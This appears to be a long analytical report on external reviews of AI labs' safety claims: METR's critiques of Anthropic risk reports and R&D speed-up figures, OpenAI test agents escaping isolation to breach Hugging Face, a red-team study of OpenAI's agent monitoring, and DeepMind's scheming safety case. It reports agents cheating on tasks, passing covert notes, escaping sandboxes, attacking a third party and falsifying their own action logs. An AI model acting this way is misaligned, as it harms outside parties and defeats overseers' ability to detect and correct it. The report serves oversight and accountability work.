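Anthropic had three weeks for all this, and six days after it received the draft review. That was enough time to rewrite arguments but hardly enough to run serious experiments, and most of the objections that needed experiments remained. On 3 March METR still had six significant issues, four of them about whether Anthropic's tests would detect a model with bad goals. A model that recognises a test as artificial may behave well only for the test. METR also knew of bad behaviour that it thought should have made Anthropic less confident. Opus 4.6 had cheated in 19 runs of METR's own tasks, compared with 5 for its predecessor, although METR had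 used different set-ups and checks for the two models.

The fifth remaining issue was that Anthropic had not measured directly, with full effort, how well the model could reason without writing its reasoning down. The sixth was that the 2026 report omitted one of the assumptions Anthropic's conclusion had depended on in 2025, that no other major developer was using Claude at scale. METR asked Anthropic to restore it, which would have taken one sentence. Anthropic may have been reluctant because it expected some other frontier developers to use Opus 4.6, which made the assumption harder to defend.

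METR also rated 15 claims in each version on the quality of the reasoning and on whether it agreed with them. Between February and March, its ratings changed for one claim, which concerned what training is likely to produce. Anthropic only partly met METR's request for testable statements, because METR withdrew its formal objection but still criticized "a relative lack of falsifiable predictions" in its March summary.

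METR had made the same requests in the pilot in October 2025, when it recommended testing whether models can tell an evaluation from real use, finding harder tests that could establish an upper limit on their abilities, and predicting their performance in advance. Less than four months later, it made similar criticisms of the next report. The Opus 4.6 report does have a section on whether the model knows it is being tested. But METR's review improved the text of each report more than the evidence behind the next one.

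### "0 of 16"

Anthropic also had to judge whether Opus 4.6 could do AI research by itself. Its tests no longer helped much because the latest models scored close to the maximum on most of them, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software. Anthropic wrote in the sabotage report that none of the 16 believed it could.

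Five of the 16 had originally answered differently, with three saying it was likely and two saying it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. The system card included the original answers, but its "0 of 16" sentence did not mention them.

In February METR objected that the sentence somewhat overstated the result and that people might feel pressure to change an answer when the company follows up. It rated the issue as minor. The 3 March revision did not resolve it, and METR repeated the objection in its second review.

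METR learned more about the survey when it reviewed a different document, the broader Risk Report that Anthropic had published in February 2026. One section of that report relied on the same survey to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research and development (R&D). On 6 March Anthropic gave METR a private supplement with the survey's questions and some detail about the follow-up conversations. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and had told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". The accurate result was that 15 people thought the model had less than a 50% chance of meeting the threshold, and one had not answered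 the question.

The questionnaire had other weaknesses. Its lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so Anthropic could have reported 0 of 16 even if every employee had thought there was a 40% chance. The survey began by telling employees that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's policy that calls for stricter safeguards. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought the introduction and the table's wording could both nudge people towards low answers. Its own trials with software developers also made it doubt that people are good at judging how AI affects their work.

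Anthropic had a sensible reason to contact the five, since some may have misunderstood the question. But some of the other 11 could have misunderstood it too, and Anthropic did not contact them again. Its method could correct mistakes that made the model look dangerous but not those that made it look safe, a pattern typical of confirmation bias. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, and nothing in them suggested strong pressure on the five.

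### The May review

METR (2026) criticized the automated R&D section more harshly than either sabotage report. It found the evidence inadequate to support the section's conclusion, and said it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. But it agreed with the conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field of research.

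METR dropped two objections because it expected Anthropic to make revisions that addressed them. One concerned the miscounted answer, and the other concerned the published report's omission of the word "modest", which the survey had used to describe the improvements in supporting software. These revisions would make the account of the survey more accurate but would not improve the survey itself.

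The four remaining significant issues were more fundamental. Two were about the survey. Its 50% option was too broad, and employees might not be able to judge such things well. The third was that Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology, without arguing that AI research would be automated first. METR thought it probably would be, but wanted to see the argument. The last was that Anthropic had ruled out only full automation. If AI systems did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously, and the dangers Anthropic described could follow.

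METR did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons, saying it lacked the expertise. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, has since carried out a pilot review of an Anthropic risk report. It describes an approach similar to METR's, in which an outside assessor sees the private data behind the company's judgement, asks follow-up questions and publishes its own conclusion. Specialist review matters because a general-purpose evaluator like METR may have to accept a biological argument that a specialist would challenge.

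### Did the public reports change?

In the pilot, Anthropic revised its report before publishing it, so readers received the corrected account of training pressure. METR had also asked Anthropic to summarise some of the redacted material about how far the models differed in capability. In response, Anthropic explained in the final version what kind of information it had shared with METR.

METR's 2026 reviews began after publication. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 dates the public sabotage report to 10 February, the day before METR's official review started. When METR (2026) published its two reviews on 12 March, it said it expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the 3 March version, but still advised people to read its review of the February text. METR made similar comments in May about the automated R&D section.

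Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised copy of either document. The February sabotage report on its website still presents reinforcement learning as the main foreseeable source of dangerous goals, one of the arguments METR said the March revision had resolved. If Anthropic did not publish the revision elsewhere, the public can read only the version with 23 objections, not the revision that reduced them to 15.

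This fits Tetlock and colleagues' finding that people think more defensively about criticism once they have committed themselves in public. The fit is loose because the pilot also lasted ten weeks rather than three, and everyone involved treated it as practice. A simpler explanation is that a company has to finish a draft anyway, while reissuing a published report takes extra work and draws attention to its faults.

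### How much the reviews prove

The fall in objections suggests that METR's review improved Anthropic's reports, but without a comparison group, nobody knows how many of the same passages Anthropic would have fixed without METR. Anthropic's staff were still revising the pilot when METR saw it, and the internal stress-testing team was commenting on the same drafts, so some of METR's 11 net withdrawals in the pilot could reflect changes Anthropic would have made anyway. The correction about training pressure is an exception because Anthropic credited it to METR's questions.

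METR also graded its own objections and decided when Anthropic had met them. It has good reasons to be fair, but if it wants this kind of review to continue, it also has an interest in showing that it works. Its grades can also change as it learns more. METR treated the survey as a minor problem in its itemised list in February. By May it had seen the questions, and two of its four remaining significant issues were about the survey, which had not changed. A low count of issues may therefore mean that the reviewer has not yet seen enough. Four of the six significant issues in March were about the same weakness, so one good experiment could have removed most of them. A dozen small edits would have achieved less but looked better in the table. A fairer test would have someone outside both organisations grade the old and new versions without knowing which was which.

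Objections that were resolved privately are harder to assess. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR dropped three minor objections and downgraded a significant one after Anthropic gave it information that was not in the report. For example, Anthropic had reported that the new model refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier ones. METR asked why and accepted Anthropic's private explanation, but the public does not know what it was. Such disclosures did not always help Anthropic. The company told METR that one of its experiments on covert misbehaviour had methodological problems and had probably made the model look more capable than it was. METR became slightly less worried about that result and slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected faults.

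Anthropic's main conclusion, that the risk was very low, did not change after METR's objections in any of the reviews, and METR agreed with it each time. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic was right about these models, and METR's own testing supports that. But METR's agreement in 2026 relied partly on evidence that did not exist when Anthropic released the model. In March METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. By May it was relying on months of such use. That evidence can show that releasing Opus 4.6 turned out well, but a risk report is supposed to justify a release before it happens.

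METR has yet to review a report whose conclusion it thought was false, so a review of this kind might still change a verdict. In May METR wrote that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have graded some issues as critical if the answers had not been good enough. Anthropic later raised its own estimate. Its August 2026 report put the risk from misaligned models at "low" instead of "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can demand an outside audit of these reports but had not done so at the time of the article.

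## METR's finding that Anthropic understated how fast its AI was improving

In the August 2026 report that raised its estimate of misalignment risk, Anthropic also described how much its models were speeding up its own research. METR checked that description with far more access than it had for the sabotage reports. On 5 November it published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and a separate objection that the August report had understated the speed-up. Faster improvement matters for safety because it leaves a company less time to check each model before using it to build the next.

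### What Anthropic told the public in August

In May, METR complained that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility of a large speed-up before full automation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August and covering February to July, included an estimate of such a speed-up. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated R&D at "low", but with noticeably less conviction, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), because its best task-based tests no longer distinguished between strong models.

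Whether the estimated speed-up is just under or just over twofold matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

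In the public version of its report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It gave METR a more detailed private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. The central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

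The public statement, "less than two", was true of the actual figure, 1.97. But it would also have been true of 1.2, so readers could not tell that Anthropic thought it might already have crossed the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning.

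### How METR estimated the speed-up

The longer document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is based on eleven weeks of work between 12 August and 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

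The public part of the analysis uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR plotted each Anthropic model's score against time and compared the slope before and after October 2025. It dated an unreleased model by when most employees could use it. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

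That interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers error in each model's score but not the choice of models. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When it included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested this might be because Anthropic was catching up after a slow stretch, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

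The philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at about 1.4, but by different reasoning. According to Rodriguez, Ord argued that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability, so a straight line fitted to the scores would make the jump look like a lasting change of pace. METR thought the newer unreleased models made a lasting change more likely.

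METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, but thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these polls very little weight, since a researcher who sets up experiments in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run. Most of its team settled on a speed-up of about a factor of two, and METR wrote that it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

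The evidence that Anthropic understated its progress in August is the review's 1.97 and the private wording, which Anthropic already had when it published. METR's 1.9 in this assessment is close to that figure, but it describes October, so it can't show what Anthropic should have written in August. It also includes two unreleased models that, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, finished training after the period that the August report covered.

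Anthropic could also have argued that the threshold covers only the part of the speed-up caused by AI. On that reading, October falls below the threshold by METR's own figures, because an increase of 0.9 times the old rate, with 80% of it due to AI, gives a factor of about 1.7. METR's uncertainty is too wide for this to settle the matter, but it would have been disagreement backed by evidence. Anthropic did not make this argument in its public reply.

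### McCandlish's reply

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on X the same day. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* identifies him as the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, which makes him one of the two people who approve its risk reports. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post in full.

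He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and that METR had been completely free to form its own view. He also repeated, without disputing it, METR's warning that the pace could increase further by default. He did not question METR's method, though companies often do when a finding is unwelcome.

He did not specify the size of the speed-up, writing that "it's hard to say exactly how much". This is fair, given METR's range, but he gave no range of his own and did not say which conclusions he did not share. He also did not mention the August report in the post, or respond to METR's published criticism that the report's wording gave readers less information than the company had.

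McCandlish defended the redactions. He wrote, "We redacted a lot", and accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that what was driving the speed-up was commercially sensitive, and that publishing it could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, but he was still weighing it.

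He promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of progress, including where it stood against its policy, along with new safety and security steps.

### Taking METR's word for it

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It admitted that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

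The redactions limit outside criticism, as the dispute with Ord shows. Ord raised a reasonable objection to the benchmark trend. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the trend was not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had left in. Both may be right, but they can't settle the argument without the redacted evidence. According to Rodriguez, METR says that evidence made it take the finding more seriously, but outside critics can't check this.

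Readers also have to trust METR's judgment, not only its honesty. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. For example, METR looked for shortages of computing power, data and new algorithms, and concluded that nothing obvious would slow progress over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times as it received more information. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic cut the analysis of these bottlenecks. Another expert team might have read the same data differently, but outsiders have no way to check.

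Anthropic had a serious reason for the cuts. METR's data covered how efficient the company's algorithms had become, what each area of training consumed, and which people had contributed what. A rival that learned which uses of AI had worked could skip the ones that had not. If the danger lies in the speed of progress, publishing those details could add to it. The cuts also do not look like an attempt to hide criticism, because Anthropic let METR publish an unwelcome conclusion, even though it removed much of the support for it. Anthropic made no redactions to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which criticized another part of the August report. That review drew only on the internal report, while METR's assessment drew on much more confidential material, so there was more to remove.

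But the same cuts protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing material would help a rival go faster. The roadmap argument is much weaker as a defence of the August wording, because a rival learns almost nothing useful from reading "roughly two" in place of "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's review, but it let METR publish the 1.97 and quote the private report, so by November it did not consider those facts too dangerous to publish, whatever it thought in August.

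A second reviewer with the same access could check METR's interpretation without publishing the details. Mowshowitz favours the journalist Kelsey Piper's blunter proposal that Congress subpoena the company.

### The threshold statement

On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It cited its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic did not announce what it would do as a result, only that it was evaluating the implications.

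Anthropic's policy allows this, since the threshold applies to speed-ups the company expects as well as those it has observed. But relying on an expected speed-up let Anthropic accept that it had crossed the threshold without accepting that it might already have done so in July, as METR thought plausible. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had gone further, concluding from the report and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic may have found the evidence about current models too uncertain, but its statement gave readers of the August report no reason to think that the sentence about a factor of two needed correcting.

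The statement came five days after METR's publication, which suggests that the publication had an effect. But Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up were already rising, from 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5. METR attributed the gap between 1.7 and its own estimate of 1.9 to newer unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, and Anthropic had the results from those models too. McCandlish had promised a verdict on the policy before anyone outside the company had time to demand one. The listing was also only weeks away, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose something this important whether or not an evaluator has raised it.

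METR may have had more influence before it published than after. It worked most closely with the two employees who, in its opinion, knew most about measuring the speed-up at Anthropic, and they spent a lot of time collecting and analyzing data for it. That work could easily have refined the company's own estimate. Most likely, Anthropic would have made this announcement anyway and METR's report brought it forward, but neither organization has published anything that would prove this.

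On the five questions, the two replies come out like this:

| Question | McCandlish's post | The filing |
|---|---|---|
| Each finding answered? | The speed-up, but not the August wording | The threshold, but not the August wording |
| Checkable evidence? | None yet | A reason, based on forecasts the public can't see |
| Concedes what is right? | Yes, in general terms | Yes, from November onwards |
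| Action and date? | A report "in the coming weeks" | Neither |
| Fix verified by an outsider? | No fix yet | No fix yet |

Both replies made concessions. McCandlish defended the redactions, but acknowledged their drawbacks and gave an argument that outsiders can at least assess. Anthropic then conceded the point with the largest consequences under its own policy. It did not correct the August report, which would have taken one sentence and a number that METR had already made public. METR has read both versions, so it could also check whether the public wording of the next report matches the private wording.

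## OpenAI after its agents breached Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's public account of the breach changed over the next five weeks, which shows what it left out at first and who supplied the missing parts.

### Who noticed what

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on isolating the models from the internet. They could still fetch software packages from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran inside its own network.

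According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the warnings began two months before the breach. In May, agents started using Artifactory to leave notes for one another, and by 26 May some had exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had crashed Artifactory, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, blocked the routes they knew about, and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July.

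The next day agents found a new way to pass notes through Artifactory and reached the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July they got into Hugging Face's live systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring and cut the agents off. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack run entirely by AI agents. In it, the company said it had told law enforcement and did not know which model was responsible.

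OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's network led its staff to stop the test. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face replied that it had already changed two of those credentials because of the attack, and that it had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory in its evidence. OpenAI announced the breach the next day.

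OpenAI would probably have found the credentials even if Hugging Face had published nothing, since the alert came from its own tools. But by then, a week had passed since Hugging Face ended the attack.

### How OpenAI's account changed

In its first post, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) accepted that its models had carried out the attack and that the attack was serious. It called the test environment "highly isolated". Directly after describing how the models got into Hugging Face's servers, it wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". OpenAI credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack on Hugging Face's systems, but gave no date for its own discovery.

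The August report makes that sentence look misleading. The 19 July alert was about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI now says played no part in the Hugging Face breach. Its staff had discovered something internally, but a reader in July would have assumed it was the attack on Hugging Face.

Reuters then reported that OpenAI had taken several days to connect its agents to the attack. Smith writes in *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face* that OpenAI told Reuters the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them. This is the clearest self-justifying reply in the case. Some details may well have been wrong, but OpenAI's own dates later confirmed the delay, and readers could not check alleged errors that OpenAI had not named.

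OpenAI itself disclosed the most embarrassing facts, none of which anyone outside the company had published. On 5 August, its executives described an internal security incident on 4 July and months of messages between agents (Fortune, 2026). The August report also disclosed the decision to let the June test continue, and OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI did not fully explain the decision, saying only that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the messages and that it was still reviewing its procedures.

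People outside OpenAI had also pressed for a fuller account. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that he also called for the details of the hack to be released for others to study. In August a coalition of 15 states demanded answers. In its announcement, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office wrongly stated that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, which only OpenAI's staff had used. OpenAI had promised more details in its first post, so the pressure may have affected how much it disclosed more than whether it disclosed anything.

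METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, published their own investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), on the same day as OpenAI's report. OpenAI had first written that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions, but the investigators concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

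Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. Within hours they worked out how to generate the codes that counted as success, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. They went to Hugging Face looking for clues about that check, which OpenAI had never built. Some also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records investigators examined contained small, successful tests of this. Developers can stop an agent that is looking for answers by hiding the answers better, but an agent that falsifies records also undermines the evidence investigators depend on.

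| Subject | OpenAI on 21 July | Later account | Who published it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unreleased model | "Pre-release" | A research model never intended for release | OpenAI, 28 July |
| Other services | Not mentioned | Agents used four accounts on four other services | OpenAI, 28 July |
| Earlier warnings | Not mentioned | Notes since May, alerts on 27 June and 5 July | OpenAI, 5 and 26 August |
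| OpenAI's discovery | "Internally", no date | Alert on 19 July, link to Hugging Face on 20 July | Reuters reported a delay, then OpenAI gave the dates |
| Motive | To get the test's solutions | Mainly to learn how the scoring worked | METR and Redwood, 26 August |
| Scale | Not given | About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and 700 joined the attack | METR and Redwood, 26 August |

### What the investigators could examine

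OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days. They reported gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. At first they had about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the end they had about 1,300, covering nearly every agent that had used the main message board. They checked the coverage by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. The extra visits also corrected mistakes. Until the third visit, the investigators thought a recurring word in the messages was the name of a project phase, when it was the name of an agent, usually one of the main organisers.

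The agreed scope was narrower, covering 26 June to 13 July and seven questions about how the agents had behaved. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators thought it had, because impossible tasks push agents to look for ways to cheat.

The May warnings and the 19 July attack on OpenAI's own systems fell outside those dates. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its internal investigation and its planned repairs. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI's admissions about the warnings and its account of the repairs therefore rest on its own word. OpenAI also had the security firm CrowdStrike validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers, so its review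 was not independent.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except the broad scope and terms of their work. The investigators wrote that, apart from the cuts they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their private report had over a hundred direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, so they paraphrased others.

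Wijk and colleagues acknowledged two other weaknesses. They had worried that a report could discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, although they stood by their conclusions. They took no payment, but Moore and colleagues' experiments suggest that people can be poor judges of how much such considerations have influenced them. Wijk and colleagues also could not read millions of words themselves, so they gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face. They caught it making errors and describing agents' actions too charitably. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

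### California's suit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control. The state claims that this made OpenAI a public nuisance and broke state law against unfair business practices. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the conduct. No court has tested the allegations.

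Bonta called the breach "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The state says the number comes from OpenAI, which told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not all successful attacks. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the state, OpenAI had made only 27 of these incidents public. If both figures are right, the public learned of most of the incidents only because a state official had the power to ask. OpenAI could have had good reasons for leaving some out, for example if they were trivial, but it would need to explain how it chose.

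OpenAI's report supports part of the state's case. OpenAI has admitted that it missed signals and that its staff let a test continue after finding agents misusing Artifactory. It has not admitted that it knew the environment was unsafe, that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" or that it misled the public. The complaint says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, but according to OpenAI's August report, the first alert came from its own monitoring.

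The state also alleges that another agent escaped during a training run on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. OpenAI reportedly detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before staff intervened. If so, OpenAI had become much faster at noticing an escape but still had no automatic way to stop this one.

OpenAI had called the breach a "warning shot" for the world, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In response to the suit, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that California seemed to be singling out the company over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". There is some evidence that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. In August OpenAI disclosed that UK AISI had recorded 19 cases of models going beyond the limits of its cyber tests, 17 of which involved another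 developer's models. But OpenAI could still have handled a shared problem badly, and the reported statement did not address the 27 incidents or the missed warnings.

Pusateri also said OpenAI had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent report, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. But the independent report is a weak defence, because its scope excluded the safeguards California is suing over. The state alleges that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted correspondence. OpenAI may be saving its evidence for court, where a careless admission could hurt its case.

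### The monitoring pilot

On 21 July, the day OpenAI announced the breach, a METR researcher and a Redwood researcher began a separate three-week study of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents for misbehaviour. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that the researchers had access to the company's code, the monitor's settings and internal documents, and interviewed about a dozen staff. They found several new weaknesses that could have let agents avoid monitoring.

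The evaluators gave OpenAI's researchers and security staff a 61-page report. On 22 October, ten weeks after the study ended, they published a short summary. OpenAI had the right to redact it, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Readers therefore can't tell whether the summary omits something important, whereas the Hugging Face investigators had been able to tell readers about such omissions. Keeping the full report private was reasonable, since a public guide to a monitor's weaknesses would help anyone trying to evade it, but that doesn't justify keeping the existence of redactions private.

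OpenAI told METR that it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR said it had not evaluated this claim. OpenAI also said publicly that the findings had "helped strengthen safeguards" as it expanded the system. It did not dispute the findings or defend the old system, so its reply is not self-justifying, but the public has no independent evidence that the repairs work.

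The phrase "production safeguards" is also ambiguous. OpenAI's August report distinguished its production environments from the research settings where the agents that breached Hugging Face had run. If OpenAI meant "production" in the same sense in October, its assurance may not cover research settings like those. It might instead have meant the monitoring system in live use. Either way, readers can't tell how many weaknesses OpenAI left out or why.

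### What a verified fix would have required

To verify the patches, the evaluators would first have needed a list of every weakness in the 61-page report, showing which ones OpenAI had patched and why it had left any others unpatched. They would then have needed access to the current system. Their study covered the system on and before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) quotes METR as saying that the study did not establish "the expanded system's current coverage".

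Next, they would have had to repeat their original attacks and try new ones, because blocking the known routes can leave others open. OpenAI blocked the known routes through Artifactory on 5 and 6 July, and by 8 July agents had found another through the same software.

Finally, the evaluators would have needed permission to publish the result. They could have published the number of weaknesses, how many remained at the retest and the date without helping an attacker. They would also have had to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important from the published result.

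OpenAI's two replies compare as follows on the five questions.

| Question | The breach, up to 26 August | The monitoring weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Each finding answered? | Mostly, with the handling of early warnings still under review | Only those affecting "production safeguards" |
| Checkable evidence? | Yes for the attack itself, but only OpenAI's word on the earlier warnings | None in public |
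| Concedes what is right? | Yes, including missed warnings | Yes, in general terms |
| Action and date? | Dated steps in July, then a longer plan | Patches, some time before 22 October |
| Fix verified by an outsider? | No, the investigators' scope excluded repairs | No |

OpenAI's reply about the breach is much fuller than its reply about the monitoring weaknesses, partly because Hugging Face, the press and several states were all asking questions about the breach. Few people outside OpenAI could have asked about the monitoring weaknesses, since the report on them was private. OpenAI has since made agreements with four evaluators. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes one that includes the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of the work. But OpenAI could have had its patches checked without a new kind of agreement. In August it had twice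 invited the Hugging Face investigators back to fill gaps in their evidence, and it could also have invited Rein and Kaufman back once the patches were in place.

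## An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

The team that reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case in April 2026 had a published paper and little contact with the company, whereas Rein and Kaufman could read OpenAI's code and interview its staff. The team's findings, and DeepMind's apparent silence about them, are a test of what outsiders can achieve without inside access.

### What DeepMind claimed

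In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published tests for the abilities an AI model would need for scheming, or secretly pursuing goals its developers do not share. Their paper included a safety case for using a model inside the company. They claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly could not cause severe harm by scheming, even if it had bad goals.

The argument starts from two abilities that such a model would need. Situational awareness is the ability to discover and use facts about its own circumstances, such as which settings limit what it can do. Stealth is the ability to get around the people and systems watching it. DeepMind required only "basic" situational awareness but set the threshold for stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. It reasoned that ordinary oversight of employees has historically stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging a company,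 and that an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill.

The second half of the argument is that the model lacks these abilities. According to its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the model solved two of five stealth challenges and two of 11 on situational awareness. The company concluded that the model had reached none of its danger thresholds, in this or any other area, and was unlikely to pose a significant risk of severe harm.

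An argument from inability can be made without knowing the model's goals, but it will stop holding as developers make their models more capable. DeepMind expected its case to hold for immediate successors over about four months.

### How the reviewers worked

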